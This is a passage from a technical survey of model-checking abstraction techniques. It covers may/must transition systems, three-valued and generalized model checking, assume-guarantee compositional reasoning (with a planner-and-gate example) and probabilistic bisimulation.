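A ranking function can also come from a neural network trained on sample runs, since the proof depends only on checking the function afterwards. A solver has to show that the function decreases on every relevant step, including steps that no sample contained. If it finds a step where the function doesn't decrease, that step can be used as a new training example. Networks usually output real numbers, which can decrease forever without going below 0, as in the sequence 1, ½, ¼, and so on. The solver must therefore also show that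 the output has a lower bound and that each decrease is at least some fixed positive amount. If these checks succeed for all relevant states, the proof is as good as one with a handwritten ranking function. The program may still terminate if they fail.

### Replacing "eventually" with "within k steps"

A deadline avoids the need for ranking functions. Biere and colleagues define "p within k steps" as A(p ∨ Xp ∨ … ∨ Xᵏp), where Xᵏ is the next-step operator applied k times. This formula implies AF p, and the converse holds in a finite system if k is at least the number of states. In a system that never gets stuck, the formula is a safety property, because any violation shows up after k steps.

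A deadline is also more useful to engineers than "eventually". They lose nothing by asking for a deadline when they use a plain finite over-approximation, because a model of this kind with n states can be used to prove AF p only if p holds within n − 1 steps.

But if the chosen k is too small, the new property is false of a system that satisfies AF p. For the countdown with arbitrary input, every k is too small. The same is true of many concurrent programs that rely on weak fairness, which guarantees that a process eventually gets a turn but doesn't limit the wait. A bound that depends on the input, such as "within y steps", would be true of the countdown, but the model would then have to keep track of y. Even with a fixed deadline, a step counter can multiply the number of states by k + 1. Biere and colleagues call a translation that always counts up to the number of states in the system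 "extremely inefficient", and they include it only as an illustration.

Requiring p within k steps doesn't remove the need to rule out deadlock either. A safety checker verifies that no run takes k steps without reaching p, but a system that stops before step k can satisfy this without ever reaching p.

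## Models with may and must transitions, and three-valued answers, from 1988

Existential abstraction makes AG EF off true of the three-state model, although it is false of the machine. A model can avoid this error if it also records which steps every represented state can take. Models with both kinds of information were first used to write specifications.

### Required and allowed steps

*A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988) introduced modal transition systems, which let designers refine a specification in stages. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) explains the need for them with the example of a measuring device. One specification describes a cycle of request, poll and report. Another requires the device to log every value it polls. If an implementation must be bisimilar to its specification, no device can meet both, because the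 first has no log step and the second has no request or report step.

A modal transition system distinguishes the steps an implementation must have from those it may have. Every must transition is also a may transition, and any step that is not a may transition is forbidden. If one specification allows but does not require logging, and another allows but does not require requests and reports, a device that repeats request, poll, log and report meets both.

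In 2001, *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems*, by Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan, used the same structure to abstract programs. The choice of abstract states determines the transitions. The may transitions are those of existential abstraction. The model has a must transition from a to b if every concrete state of a can step to a concrete state of b.

Labels follow a similar rule. A basic fact is true at an abstract state a if it is true in all the concrete states merged into a, false if it is false in all of them, and unknown otherwise. Merged states therefore no longer have to agree on every fact in the property.

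Finding the must transitions takes about as much work as finding the may transitions. For a may transition from a to b, a solver looks for a concrete state of a with a step into b. For a must transition, it has to show that every concrete state of a has such a step. If the solver stops without an answer, keeping the may transition and leaving out the must transition is always safe.

The models that Dams and colleagues built in the 1990s also had may and must transitions, but a must transition did not have to be a may transition. Antonik and colleagues point out that such a "mixed" specification can require a transition that it also forbids, so it may have no implementation. A model derived from a real system always has at least one implementation, the system itself.

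### Modal refinement

Modal refinement says when one system fits the description that another gives. Let R relate states of C to states of A. C refines A if R relates their initial states and, whenever R relates s to a:

- every basic fact that is true or false at a has the same value at s;
- for every may transition from s to s′, there is a may transition from a to some a′ such that R relates s′ to a′;
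- for every must transition from a to a′, there is a must transition from s to some s′ such that R relates s′ to a′.

In a concrete system, every step is both a may and a must transition, and no label is unknown.

Simulation and bisimulation are the two extremes of this relation. If A has no must transitions, the third condition holds trivially, and the relation is simulation. If every may transition of A is also a must transition and all labels are known, the conditions require matching in both directions, which is bisimulation. In models between these extremes, an engineer can keep exact information about some steps and only an upper bound on others.

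### Three-valued answers

With two kinds of transition, a formula can be true, false or unknown at an abstract state. "Not" exchanges true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. "And" is true if both parts are true, false if at least one part is false, and otherwise unknown. For the next-step operators, the conditions for true and false depend on the transitions as follows, and the value is unknown if neither condition holds.

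| Formula | True at a if | False at a if |
|---|---|---|
| AX φ | φ is true at every may successor of a | φ is false at some must successor of a |
| EX φ | φ is true at some must successor of a | φ is false at every may successor of a |

So EF p is true if a path of must transitions leads to a state where p is true. It is false if p is false at every state that may transitions can reach.

The preservation theorem covers the whole modal μ-calculus, and therefore all of CTL*. If a concrete state s refines an abstract state a, every formula that is true or false at a has the same value at s.

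The proof is by induction on the formula, as for bisimulation, but each case needs matching in only one direction. If EX φ is true at a, then φ is true at some must successor of a, and the third condition of refinement gives s a successor that refines it. If EX φ is false at a, then φ is false at every may successor of a, and by the second condition every successor of s refines one of these. The cases for AX are the same with true and false exchanged. "Always" and "eventually" repeat these next-step conditions, and each repetition preserves truth and falsehood in the same way.

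Godefroid's *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* also gives the converse for finite models. If every formula with a definite value at a has the same value at s, then s refines a. This is the three-valued counterpart of the Hennessy–Milner theorem.

For each part of the formula, a checker can compute the states where it is true and the states where it is false, which takes about as long as two ordinary checks. Godefroid describes a shortcut that runs an ordinary checker on a pessimistic and an optimistic copy of the model. As he defines it, the pessimistic copy has all the may transitions and uses them for existential claims as well. This is harmless if the may and must transitions are the same, but on the three-state model the shortcut would report that AG EF off is true, which is the error that must transitions are meant to prevent.

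### The machine again

Only two of the five steps in the three-state model are must transitions, the one from idle to busy and the one from off to itself. Busy has no outgoing must transitions because busy-b cannot step to idle or off, and busy-a cannot step to a busy state.

| Formula | Value in the three-state model | Value in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| AG(off → AG off) | true | true |
| AG EF off | unknown | false |
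| AF off | unknown | false |
| EF off | unknown | true |

AG EF off is no longer wrongly true. No path of must transitions leads from busy to off, so EF off is not true at busy. A may transition leads from busy to off, so EF off is not false there either.

Splitting busy gives a definite answer, because the resulting model is the original machine. Idle then has a must transition to busy-b, where EF off is false, so AG EF off is false.

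### How splitting a state can lose information

In a larger system, splitting one abstract state usually leaves others merged, and must transitions can then disappear. *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL*, by Shoham and Grumberg, gives the example of a program that starts with any positive number x. It adds 1 if x is large and 2 if x is small, and then enters a loop. In each round it sets x to −1 if x is odd and adds 1 if x is even. The program can reach a state where x ≤ 0.

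The first model records only whether the program has entered the loop and whether x is positive. A must transition leads from the starting state to "in the loop, x > 0", so EX(x > 0) is true. From there, odd values of x go to −1 and even values stay positive, so neither step is a must transition and EF(x ≤ 0) is unknown.

Adding the predicate "x is odd" makes the loop exact, because there are now must transitions from even to odd and from odd to −1. But an odd starting value becomes even if it is large and stays odd if it is small, and for even values it is the other way round, so neither starting state still has a must transition into the loop. EF(x ≤ 0) remains unknown, and EX(x > 0) changes from true to unknown.

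Godefroid and colleagues had proposed keeping the old merged states next to the new ones. This makes EX(x > 0) true again, because the must transition to the old state "in the loop, x > 0" remains. It doesn't help with EF(x ≤ 0), because the old state has no must transition to x ≤ 0.

### Must transitions to sets of states

Shoham and Grumberg instead let a must transition lead from an abstract state a to a set of abstract states, provided that every concrete state of a can step to a concrete state of at least one member of the set. EX φ is then true at a if a has a must transition to a set in which φ is true at every member. In the example, both starting states have a must transition to the set containing the "odd" and "even" loop states. EF(x ≤ 0) is true at both loop states, so it is true at both starting states.

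According to Antonik and colleagues, Larsen and Liu Xinxin had used such transitions in 1990 to describe all the solutions of equations between processes. Shoham and Grumberg proved that with these transitions, splitting states never turns a definite answer into an unknown one. On finite systems, their refinement loop always ends with true or false.

These transitions also give a definite answer for AF off without splitting busy. Busy-a can return to idle and busy-b can stay busy, so busy has a must transition to the set {idle, busy}. Idle has a must transition to busy. The machine can therefore always take another step that avoids off, so AF off is false.

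Must transitions to sets of states can also show that a system never gets stuck, which an over-approximation alone cannot. Busy has no must transition to any single state, but it has one to {idle, busy, off}, because both concrete states it represents can take some step. If every abstract state reachable by may transitions has a must transition to some set, the concrete system has no reachable deadlock. A universal liveness property that is true over the may transitions then carries over to the concrete system. Shoham and Grumberg assume deadlock freedom and add such must transitions automatically, so an engineer who wants to prove deadlock freedom has to check those transitions against the system.

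A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of states that a must transition could target, so computing all the must transitions can take exponential time. After splitting states, Shoham and Grumberg reuse the old must transitions by replacing each target with its parts. Their later algorithm, in *3-Valued Abstraction*, looks for a must transition only when checking the formula requires one. For a part of the μ-calculus that includes CTL, its running time grows with n² times the length of the formula.

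That paper also introduces may transitions to sets, which help when abstract states overlap. Suppose a concrete state has a single successor, where p and q are both true. Two abstract states describe this successor, but one records only p and the other only q. We can prove AX p if the model has only a may transition to the first, and AX q if it has only a may transition to the second. If it has both transitions, we can prove neither formula. We can prove both if we treat the two transitions as alternative descriptions of the same step.

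In *On the Consistency, Expressiveness, and Precision of Partial Modeling Formalisms*, Wei, Gurfinkel and Chechik proved that models with must transitions to sets can describe the same collections of concrete systems as models without them, though the models' sizes may differ exponentially. Under the usual semantics, models with these transitions still give definite answers more often. Because transitions to sets are hard to store in binary decision diagrams, Wei and colleagues devised a semantics that makes mixed models equally precise.

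### Must transitions backwards

EF off is still unknown in the three-state model, even with transitions to sets, because it is true at busy-a and false at busy-b. *Abstraction for Falsification*, by Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh, adds backward must transitions. A backward must transition from a to b means that every concrete state of b has a predecessor in a. For example, under the assignment x := x − 3, the abstract state x > 6 has no ordinary must transition to itself, since 7, 8 and 9 all drop to 6 or less. It does have a backward one, because any value above 6 can result from a value 3 higher.

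In the machine, idle is a predecessor of both busy states, and busy-a is a predecessor of off. A chain of backward must transitions therefore leads from idle to off. Tracing it back from off gives the real run idle, busy-a, off, so EF off is true of the machine.

In general, such a chain shows only that some concrete state represented by the first abstract state can reach the last abstract state. Here the answer is definite because Idle represents a single concrete state. Ball and colleagues want to find errors rather than prove their absence, so they need only one concrete state that violates the property. They use six truth values, including "true in at least one represented state" and "false in at least one represented state".

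### Generalized model checking

Some answers are unknown only because the semantics evaluates each part of a formula separately. If p is unknown at a state, then p ∨ ¬p is also unknown, although it is true in every concrete system. Godefroid gives the example of a program that sets x to 2·f(x) and y to f(y), where f is an unknown function on integers. The formula has two parts. The first requires y to be odd after this step, and the second requires x to be odd or y to be even at all times. After the step, x is even and the parity of y is unknown, so both parts are unknown. But since x is even, the second part requires y to be even, which contradicts the first, so the formula is false whatever f is.

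The thorough semantics of Bruns and Godefroid (2000) finds such answers. It counts a formula as true if every concrete system that refines the model satisfies it, and as false if none does. Generalized model checking computes this value by testing whether some concrete system refines the model and satisfies the formula, then repeating the test for the formula's negation. This amounts to ordinary model checking when the model is fully known, and to checking whether the formula is satisfiable when everything in the model is unknown.

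The table shows how the cost depends on the length of the formula.

| Logic | Ordinary or three-valued checking | Satisfiability | Generalized model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | linear | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| μ-calculus | in NP and co-NP | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

EXPTIME-complete problems need exponential time in the worst case, and 2EXPTIME-complete ones need doubly exponential time. However, formulas are usually short, and the running time grows only quadratically with the size of the model for CTL and polynomially for LTL.

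The extra computation often doesn't change the answer. The two semantics agree if the labels are the only unknowns in the model and no basic fact appears in the formula both with and without "not" (once "not" has been pushed inwards). They can disagree when transitions can be unknown too, as with AX p ∧ ¬AX q, even though neither p nor q appears in both forms. Suppose a state's only may transition is not a must transition and leads to a state where p and q are both false. The formula is then unknown at the first state, but it is false in every concrete system the model describes. If the system has the transition, AX p is false. If it doesn't, AX q is true because there is no successor.

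Rewriting a formula can sometimes let the ordinary check give the precise answer, without extra computation. Antonik and colleagues consider "p never holds before r", written A((¬p ∨ AG ¬r) W r), where W is like U but doesn't require r ever to hold. In their example, p is true and r is unknown in the first state, and both are false afterwards. If r is true in the first state, no state comes before it, and if r is false there, it never holds. The formula is true either way, but the ordinary answer is unknown. Replacing AG ¬r with AX AG ¬r makes the ordinary answer true. They report that every formula in a public collection of common specification patterns either needs no change or has a rewriting of this kind.

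Generalized model checking cannot determine whether AG EF off holds from the three-state model. A system in which every busy state can switch off refines the model and satisfies the formula, but the machine also refines the model and violates the formula. The model lacks the information needed to decide, so the engineer has to split its busy state.

### Refinement and inclusion of implementations

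Modal refinement also misses some cases. If S refines T, then every implementation of S is an implementation of T, but the converse fails. Beneš, Křetínský and colleagues (2009), in *Checking Thorough Refinement on Modal Transition Systems Is EXPTIME-Complete*, give a small example:

- S may step to a second state, which may step back.
- T may step to a state that must step back, or to one that can never step.

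In any actual system, each state either has a next step or has none, so every implementation of S also implements T. But S does not refine T, because the step back from S's second state is optional. That state therefore matches neither the state of T that must step nor the one that cannot.

Modal refinement can be checked in polynomial time. Antonik and colleagues thought in 2008 that deciding inclusion of implementations was probably PSPACE-complete, but Beneš and colleagues proved a year later that it is EXPTIME-complete. Deciding inclusion takes only polynomial time if T is deterministic. Because modal refinement can fail even when inclusion holds, an engineer who replaces one abstract model with another may find that the refinement check rejects a correct replacement. This does not make any proof about a concrete system unsound.

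### When a finite abstraction exists

Finite models with fairness constraints are enough to prove any true universal property. Dams and Namjoshi (2004), in *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking*, showed that they are not enough for existential properties, even with must transitions added.

Their first counterexample has infinitely many initial states. Each has a single run, which passes through some number of p-states and then stays in a q-state forever. There is no upper limit on the number of p-states across these runs. The existential safety property E(p W q) is true at every initial state. Suppose it can be proved on a finite model with ordinary must transitions. Then one of the model's initial states stands for infinitely many concrete ones, and a run of must transitions from it satisfies p W q. If that run stays in p-states forever, each of those concrete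 states also has a run that does so, but none has one. If it reaches q after k steps, each of those concrete states reaches q within k steps, but only finitely many do.

Must transitions to sets solve this case with two abstract states, P for all the p-states and Q for the q-states. Every p-state can step to a p-state or to a q-state, so P has a must transition to {P, Q}, and Q has one to itself. E(p W q) is therefore true at P.

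Liveness also needs fairness. In another of their examples, an integer x starts with any value, and each step adds or subtracts 1. EF(x = 0) is true, but the number of steps needed has no upper limit, so a finite model with ordinary must transitions cannot prove it, with or without fairness. If must transitions can lead to sets of states, the state x ≠ 0 has one to {x = 0, x ≠ 0}, but x may still never reach 0. A fairness condition can exclude that, and the engineer justifies the condition by always choosing the step that brings x closer to 0.

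Dams and Namjoshi combined these ingredients in focused transition systems, which can split an abstract state into cases without taking a step. Namjoshi had already needed such a case split in *Abstraction for Branching Time Properties*, when abstracting a program together with its property. With focused transition systems, every μ-calculus property that is true of a system can be proved on a finite abstraction. For CTL and the μ-calculus, the size of this abstraction is proportional to the length of the formula.

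The proof builds this abstraction from the formula rather than from the system, so one model serves every system that satisfies the formula. In *Automata as Abstractions*, Dams and Namjoshi simplify the idea further by using tree automata, which accept or reject whole branching systems, as the abstract models. The automaton for a property abstracts exactly the systems that have the property, and checking the property on it is trivial. All the difficulty is in showing that the automaton abstracts the system, which is the same as proving that the system has the property.

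## Verifying components separately with the simulation preorder, from 1985

Ten components with 100 states each can have 10²⁰ combined states, so checking components one at a time could save much work. But a component usually works correctly only if the components around it behave as its designers expected. In 1985 Pnueli proposed stating such expectations in formulas of the form ⟨φ⟩ M ⟨ψ⟩, meaning that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies the assumption φ, the system also satisfies the guarantee ψ. Researchers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, traces its key idea to work by Misra and Chandy in 1981 and by Jones in 1983.

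Suppose a planner proposes actions and a gate has to approve them. The current proposal is "none", "safe" or "unsafe", and it takes effect whenever the gate is open. The gate starts closed. If the gate is closed and the proposal is safe, the gate opens at the next step and closes again one step later. If the proposal is "none" or "unsafe", a closed gate stays closed. The requirement is AG ¬(open ∧ unsafe).

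The gate cannot guarantee this alone, because a planner could replace a safe proposal with an unsafe one just as the gate opens. The guarantee also requires the assumption AG((safe ∧ ¬open) → AX safe), meaning that the planner never replaces a safe proposal with an unsafe one while the gate is closed.

### Parallel composition

Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, built assume-guarantee reasoning on simulation. Their components all step at the same time, like the parts of a circuit with a shared clock. The parallel composition M₁ ‖ M₂ is the following transition system:

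- Its states are the pairs (s, t) of a state of M₁ and a state of M₂ that agree on every basic fact the two components share.
- A pair is initial if s and t are both initial.
- It can step from (s, t) to (s′, t′) if M₁ can step from s to s′ and M₂ from t to t′.
- A pair has the labels of both its states.

A component's labels include the facts it reads as well as those it controls. The planner's states therefore record whether the gate is open, and the gate's states record the current proposal.

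Two components that can each always take a step alone may deadlock when composed. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) gives the example of a shared variable x that one component must set to 1 and the other must leave at 0. Liveness properties might then fail to carry over. Grumberg and Long rule out such deadlocks by using Moore machines, which accept every combination of inputs at every step, and by letting only one machine control each output.

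### The monotonicity lemma

The method depends on the fact that if A simulates M₁, then A ‖ M₂ simulates M₁ ‖ M₂. To prove this, let R be a simulation between M₁ and A, and assume that both use the same atomic propositions. Relating (s, t) to (a, t) whenever R relates s to a then gives a simulation between M₁ ‖ M₂ and A ‖ M₂.

- Since a has the same labels as s, it agrees with t wherever s does. So (a, t) is a state of A ‖ M₂, and it has the same labels as (s, t).
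- If M₁ ‖ M₂ steps from (s, t) to (s′, t′), then M₁ steps from s to s′, and A can match this with a step from a to some a′ that R relates to s′. Since a′ has the same labels as s′, it agrees with t′. So A ‖ M₂ can step from (a, t) to (a′, t′), and these states are related again.
- Initial states match in the same way.

Grumberg and Long's version also covers fairness constraints, by matching whole fair runs instead of single steps (the "exists" form of fair simulation).

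Since simulation preserves ACTL*, the lemma gives the basic rule:

1. Check that A simulates M₁.
2. Check the ACTL* property φ on A ‖ M₂.
3. Conclude that φ is true of M₁ ‖ M₂.

For the planner, let A have six states, one for each combination of a proposal and a gate position. A can start in any of them. From "safe, closed" it can step only to states with a safe proposal, and from every other state it can step anywhere. The real planner may have millions of states for its map, memory and search. A simulates the planner if the planner never changes a safe proposal while the gate is closed, whatever else it does.

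A ‖ gate has only four reachable states: three with the gate closed, one for each proposal, and one with the gate open and a safe proposal. The requirement AG ¬(open ∧ unsafe) is therefore true of A ‖ gate, and so of the real planner with the gate. The liveness property AG(safe → AF open), that the gate eventually opens for every safe proposal, also carries over. AG EF open does not carry over, because it is true of A ‖ gate only because A can always propose something safe, and the real planner may never propose anything.

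Grumberg and Long also prove that M₁ simulates M₁ ‖ M₂. Therefore, if a component satisfies an ACTL* property for all possible inputs, every system that contains the component satisfies it too. They prove that M ‖ M simulates M, so a proof can use the same component twice. Suppose that A simulates M₁, that A′ simulates A ‖ M₂, and that φ is true of M₁ ‖ A′. Then φ is true of M₁ ‖ M₂, even though M₁ was used to justify A′, the assumption under which M₁ was checked.

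### Formulas as assumptions

An engineer can also write the assumption as a formula. For every ACTL formula φ, Grumberg and Long construct a most general model T(φ), which simulates exactly those systems that satisfy φ. The engineer checks ⟨φ⟩ M ⟨ψ⟩ by composing T(φ) with M and checking ψ on the result, then uses ordinary model checking to show that the rest of the system satisfies φ.

Each state of T(φ) records which basic facts are true and which AX formulas must hold. These AX formulas come from unfolding φ. For example, A(p U q) is true if q is true now, or if p and AX A(p U q) are both true now. T(φ) can step from one state to any state where ψ is true for every AX ψ recorded in the first. A run could carry AX A(p U q) forward forever without reaching q, so a fairness constraint excludes such runs. T(φ) has a state for every set of these facts and AX formulas, so its size can be exponential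 in the length of φ.

The six-state model A is already a most general model of the planner's promise, but an existential formula such as EF p has no most general model. If T simulated exactly the systems that satisfy EF p, we could take one of those systems and delete the steps that lead to p. T would still simulate the reduced system, even though that system would no longer satisfy EF p.

Grumberg and Long's construction covers ACTL but not all of ACTL*. *An automata-theoretic approach to modular model checking* also considers guarantees in ACTL*, with assumptions in either branching-time or linear-time logic.

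Grumberg and Long tested their method on the controller of a simple processor. Its access unit handles all memory references, and its execution unit interprets instructions. One property of the access unit was false because the execution unit might request a push and a pop at the same time, which the designers had assumed would never happen. The property was true once AG(¬push ∨ ¬pop) was added as an explicit assumption, and they then used the checker to confirm that the execution unit satisfies it.

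Grumberg and Long also proved a liveness property, that the processor always eventually fetches another instruction. One of their two proofs is a chain of formulas. The execution unit never withdraws a push or pop request before the operation is complete, much as the planner must not change its proposal. Given this, the access unit completes every push and pop, and the execution unit therefore keeps fetching. Both proofs depend on a small model of the memory, and Grumberg and Long note that someone would still have to show that this model simulates the real memory.

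### When each component relies on the other

The links in that chain have an order, but sometimes two components depend on each other for the same kind of guarantee. Rushby's example is the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant real-time systems, in which clock synchronisation depends on group membership and group membership depends on clock synchronisation. A tempting rule for such cases is that if M₁ guarantees P₁ assuming P₂, and M₂ guarantees P₂ assuming P₁, then M₁ ‖ M₂ guarantees both. Rushby refutes it with two one-line programs, where x and y both start at 0:

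- M₁: wait until y = 1, then set x to 1.
- M₂: wait until x = 1, then set y to 1.

Let P₁ be "eventually x = 1" and P₂ be "eventually y = 1". Each program meets its guarantee if the other does, but when run together they wait for each other forever.

The rule becomes sound for safety if each component may rely only on the past. M₁ must ensure P₁ at time t if P₂ has held at all earlier times, and M₂ must ensure P₂ at time t if P₁ has held at all earlier times. If a run violated either property, one of them would fail first, say P₁ at time t. Since P₂ held at all earlier times, M₁ ensured P₁ at time t, which is a contradiction. At time 0 there are no earlier times, so each component must establish its property without relying on the other. In the Time-Triggered Architecture, synchronisation in one round depends on membership in the previous round, so the dependence is not really circular.

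In *Composing Specifications* (1993), Abadi and Lamport state a general principle for such proofs: each component's assumption must follow from the assumption about the whole system's environment together with the guarantees of all the components. According to McMillan, in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999), the existing circular methods, including Abadi and Lamport's, applied only to safety properties. The circular argument relies on there being a first moment of failure, and a liveness violation has no such moment.

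McMillan repairs this by doing the induction on the time at which an obligation arises. Let p be the formula "if there is a request now, a grant eventually follows". At each time on a run, p is either true or false, even though its truth depends on the future. To prove that p is always true, a proof can assume that another such formula q is true at all earlier times. The claim to check is then the LTL formula ¬(q U ¬p), which a model checker can test on one component. A proof can also assume some formulas at the same time t, as long as every cycle of assumptions includes at least one that applies only to earlier times. The false proof about x and y now fails, because at time 0 at least one of the programs would have to ensure that its variable eventually becomes 1 without assuming anything about the other.

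McMillan applied the rule to Tomasulo's algorithm, which processors use to execute instructions out of order. An instruction finishes only if its operands arrive, and they arrive only if the instructions that produce them finish. The induction works because a producing instruction always enters the processor at least one time unit before the instruction that needs its result. Together with symmetry and data abstraction, the rule reduced the proof to five model-checking problems with at most 20 state variables each. Checking them took 3.2 seconds, and the result holds for any number of registers, reservation stations and execution units, provided the arbiters are fair.

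Rushby later verified the two-component rule with the proof assistant PVS. The final proof is a short induction over time, though the first attempt was long and difficult.

The rule is sound but incomplete. In a counterexample by Namjoshi and Trefler, two components pass the values of four variables around in a circle. M₁ controls l₁ and r₁, and M₂ controls l₂ and r₂. At each step l₁ takes the value of r₂, r₁ that of l₁, l₂ that of r₁, and r₂ that of l₂. All four variables start true and stay true, but McMillan's rule cannot prove that l₁ and l₂ stay true, because the next value of l₁ depends on r₂ and neither guarantee constrains r₂.

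Namjoshi and Trefler's circular rule allows extra guarantees, here about r₁ and r₂, and is sound and complete. They also show how to translate its proofs into non-circular ones and back. Circular rules are therefore a convenience, useful because they follow the back-and-forth exchange of messages between components. Completeness is a weaker result than it sounds, because Namjoshi and Trefler prove it for the non-circular rule by using a full description of the components' behaviour as the assumption, which saves no work.

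### Learning the assumption

In *You Assume, We Guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that its success depended critically on suitable abstract models of the components, which people had to construct by hand. In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2002) automated this task by computing the weakest assumption about the environment, which allows every behaviour that cannot make the component violate the property. The computation produced no result if it ran out of memory.

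Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, approach the weakest assumption gradually with L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning finite automata. L* asks whether particular sequences of actions are acceptable, and a model checker answers by running them against M₂. From the answers L* builds a candidate assumption A about M₁, which the checker tests as follows:

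1. Check the property on A ‖ M₂. If it is false, A allows too much, and L* uses the counterexample to build a stricter candidate.
2. Otherwise, check whether A allows everything M₁ can do. If it does, the property is true of M₁ ‖ M₂.
3. If it does not, run the offending sequence of M₁ against M₂. If this violates the property, the error is real. Otherwise A was too strict, and L* builds a candidate that allows the sequence.

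The candidates are deterministic, so a candidate simulates M₁ exactly when it allows every sequence of M₁. Each candidate has more states than the one before, and none has more states than the weakest assumption, so the loop always ends, often before reaching the weakest assumption.

The learned assumption is not always smaller than the component it replaces. In one example, a channel consists of a sender and a receiver, and the property is that inputs and outputs alternate. The receiver has three states, and a two-state assumption is enough. If the receiver can also accept several messages before it produces an output, it still has three states, but the loop ends with the weakest assumption, which has four.

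Cobleigh and colleagues also tried the method on software for an experimental NASA Mars rover. It found a violation using a five-state assumption and searched at most 464 states at a time, compared with 3,630 for the whole system. But it took 8.6 seconds, while checking the whole system took 0.5 seconds.

Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, made the assumptions smaller by starting with only some of the actions that the components share and adding others when a proof needed them. For a model of a petrol station with three customers, the new method needed an assumption of 8 states and took less than 3 seconds, whereas the original method's assumption had reached 177 states when it hit the 30-minute limit. The table compares the improved method, applied to one component after another, with checking the whole system. Păsăreanu and colleagues chose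 several of the properties because learning had done badly on them before.

| System | Largest assumption | Time with learning | Time for whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol station, 5 customers | 25 states | 47 s | 0.8 s |
| User interface, 5 clients, first property | 4 states | 6.6 s | 1.2 s |
| User interface, 5 clients, second property | 76 states | did not finish | 1.5 s |
| Mars rover resource arbiter, 5 users | 12 states | 35 s | 28 s |
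| Mars rover resource arbiter, 6 users | 14 states | 92 s | ran out of memory |

Learning assumptions was slower than checking the whole system at once, until the whole system no longer fitted in memory. How the system is divided also matters. When Păsăreanu and colleagues split the user interface into just two parts, checking the second property took only 18 seconds and needed an assumption with only three states.

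*Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) tested whether a better division would help in general by trying every way of splitting each system in a set into two parts, using two different verification tools. Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems than whole-system checking in only a few cases, and those systems were only slightly larger. These results are stronger evidence than individual successes because they include the best two-way split of each system. They don't rule out gains with other algorithms. Alur, Madhusudan and Nam (2005), for instance, reported significant savings from a version of L* that stores sets of states symbolically.

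Two other approaches don't use learning:

- Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, compute the assumption as an over-approximation of the component and refine it when necessary. Unlike a learned assumption, it need not be deterministic.
- Cohen, Namjoshi and Sa'ar, in *A Dash of Fairness for Compositional Reasoning*, compute an invariant for each process that no step of another process can break. Where these invariants are too weak, the algorithm makes some of a process's local state visible to the others. The method also proves liveness under fairness, whereas standard learning algorithms handle only finite sequences and therefore only safety. It was faster than whole-system checking in almost all their experiments, sometimes by a factor of 10 to 100.

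Recent work applies assume-guarantee reasoning to other kinds of proof. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses it to find inductive invariants, and *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) apply it to components that make random choices. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) develops a general algebra for composing Moore machines with their assumptions and guarantees. For safety, it splits a component's specification into two implications, one of which is that the component's outputs meet the guarantee whenever its state is safe. The paper covers only the algebra and leaves its use in a model checker to future work.

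## Probabilistic simulation, bisimulation and abstraction, from 1991

None of the relations described so far accounts for how likely a step is. The transition system for a radio link has a step for losing a message, whether the link loses one message in ten or one in a million. Markov chains and Markov decision processes (MDPs) add these probabilities. In a Markov chain, each state has one probability distribution over next states. In an MDP, each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own distribution. A scheduler is a rule that chooses an action after every finite history, possibly at random. Each scheduler determines the probability of an event such as reaching a bad state, and verification means finding the smallest and largest such probabilities over all schedulers.

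### Matching probability distributions

Kim Larsen and Arne Skou defined probabilistic bisimulation in 1991 for systems in which each action has a single distribution. With labels on the states, it is an equivalence relation that meets two conditions whenever it relates s to t:

- s and t have the same labels.
- For every action and every group of equivalent states, s and t have the same total probability of moving into that group.

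Suppose s moves to u₁ with probability 0.3, to u₂ with 0.2 and to v with 0.5, while t moves to u₁ and v with 0.5 each. If s and t have the same labels and u₁ and u₂ are bisimilar, then s and t are bisimilar too, because both enter the group {u₁, u₂} with probability 0.5.

In the 1990s Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch extended the definition to systems with both choice and chance, where a state can have several distributions. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) gives a version without action names. Every distribution of s must agree, group by group, with a distribution of t or with a mixture of several. A scheduler can produce a mixture by choosing between distributions at random. For example, if t has one distribution with a 0.1 chance of failure and another with a 0.3 chance, choosing each half the time gives a 0.2 chance.

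Simulation needs a different way of matching, because it is not an equivalence and so does not sort the states into groups. Suppose s moves according to a distribution μ, and t answers with a distribution or mixture ν. The answer is good enough if one can divide the probability among pairs of next states (x, y) so that:

- only pairs that the simulation relates get any probability;
- the pairs with first member x get μ(x) in total, for every x;
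- the pairs with second member y get ν(y) in total, for every y.

Song and colleagues call such a division a weight function. For example, let μ give 0.5 each to x₁ and x₂, and let ν give 0.3 to y₁ and 0.7 to y₂. Suppose the simulation relates x₁ to y₁ and y₂, but x₂ only to y₂. Giving 0.3 to (x₁, y₁), 0.2 to (x₁, y₂) and 0.5 to (x₂, y₂) meets all three conditions. If ν gave 0.6 to y₁, no division would work, because only x₁ can pair with y₁ and x₁ has only 0.5.

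### Which PCTL formulas carry over

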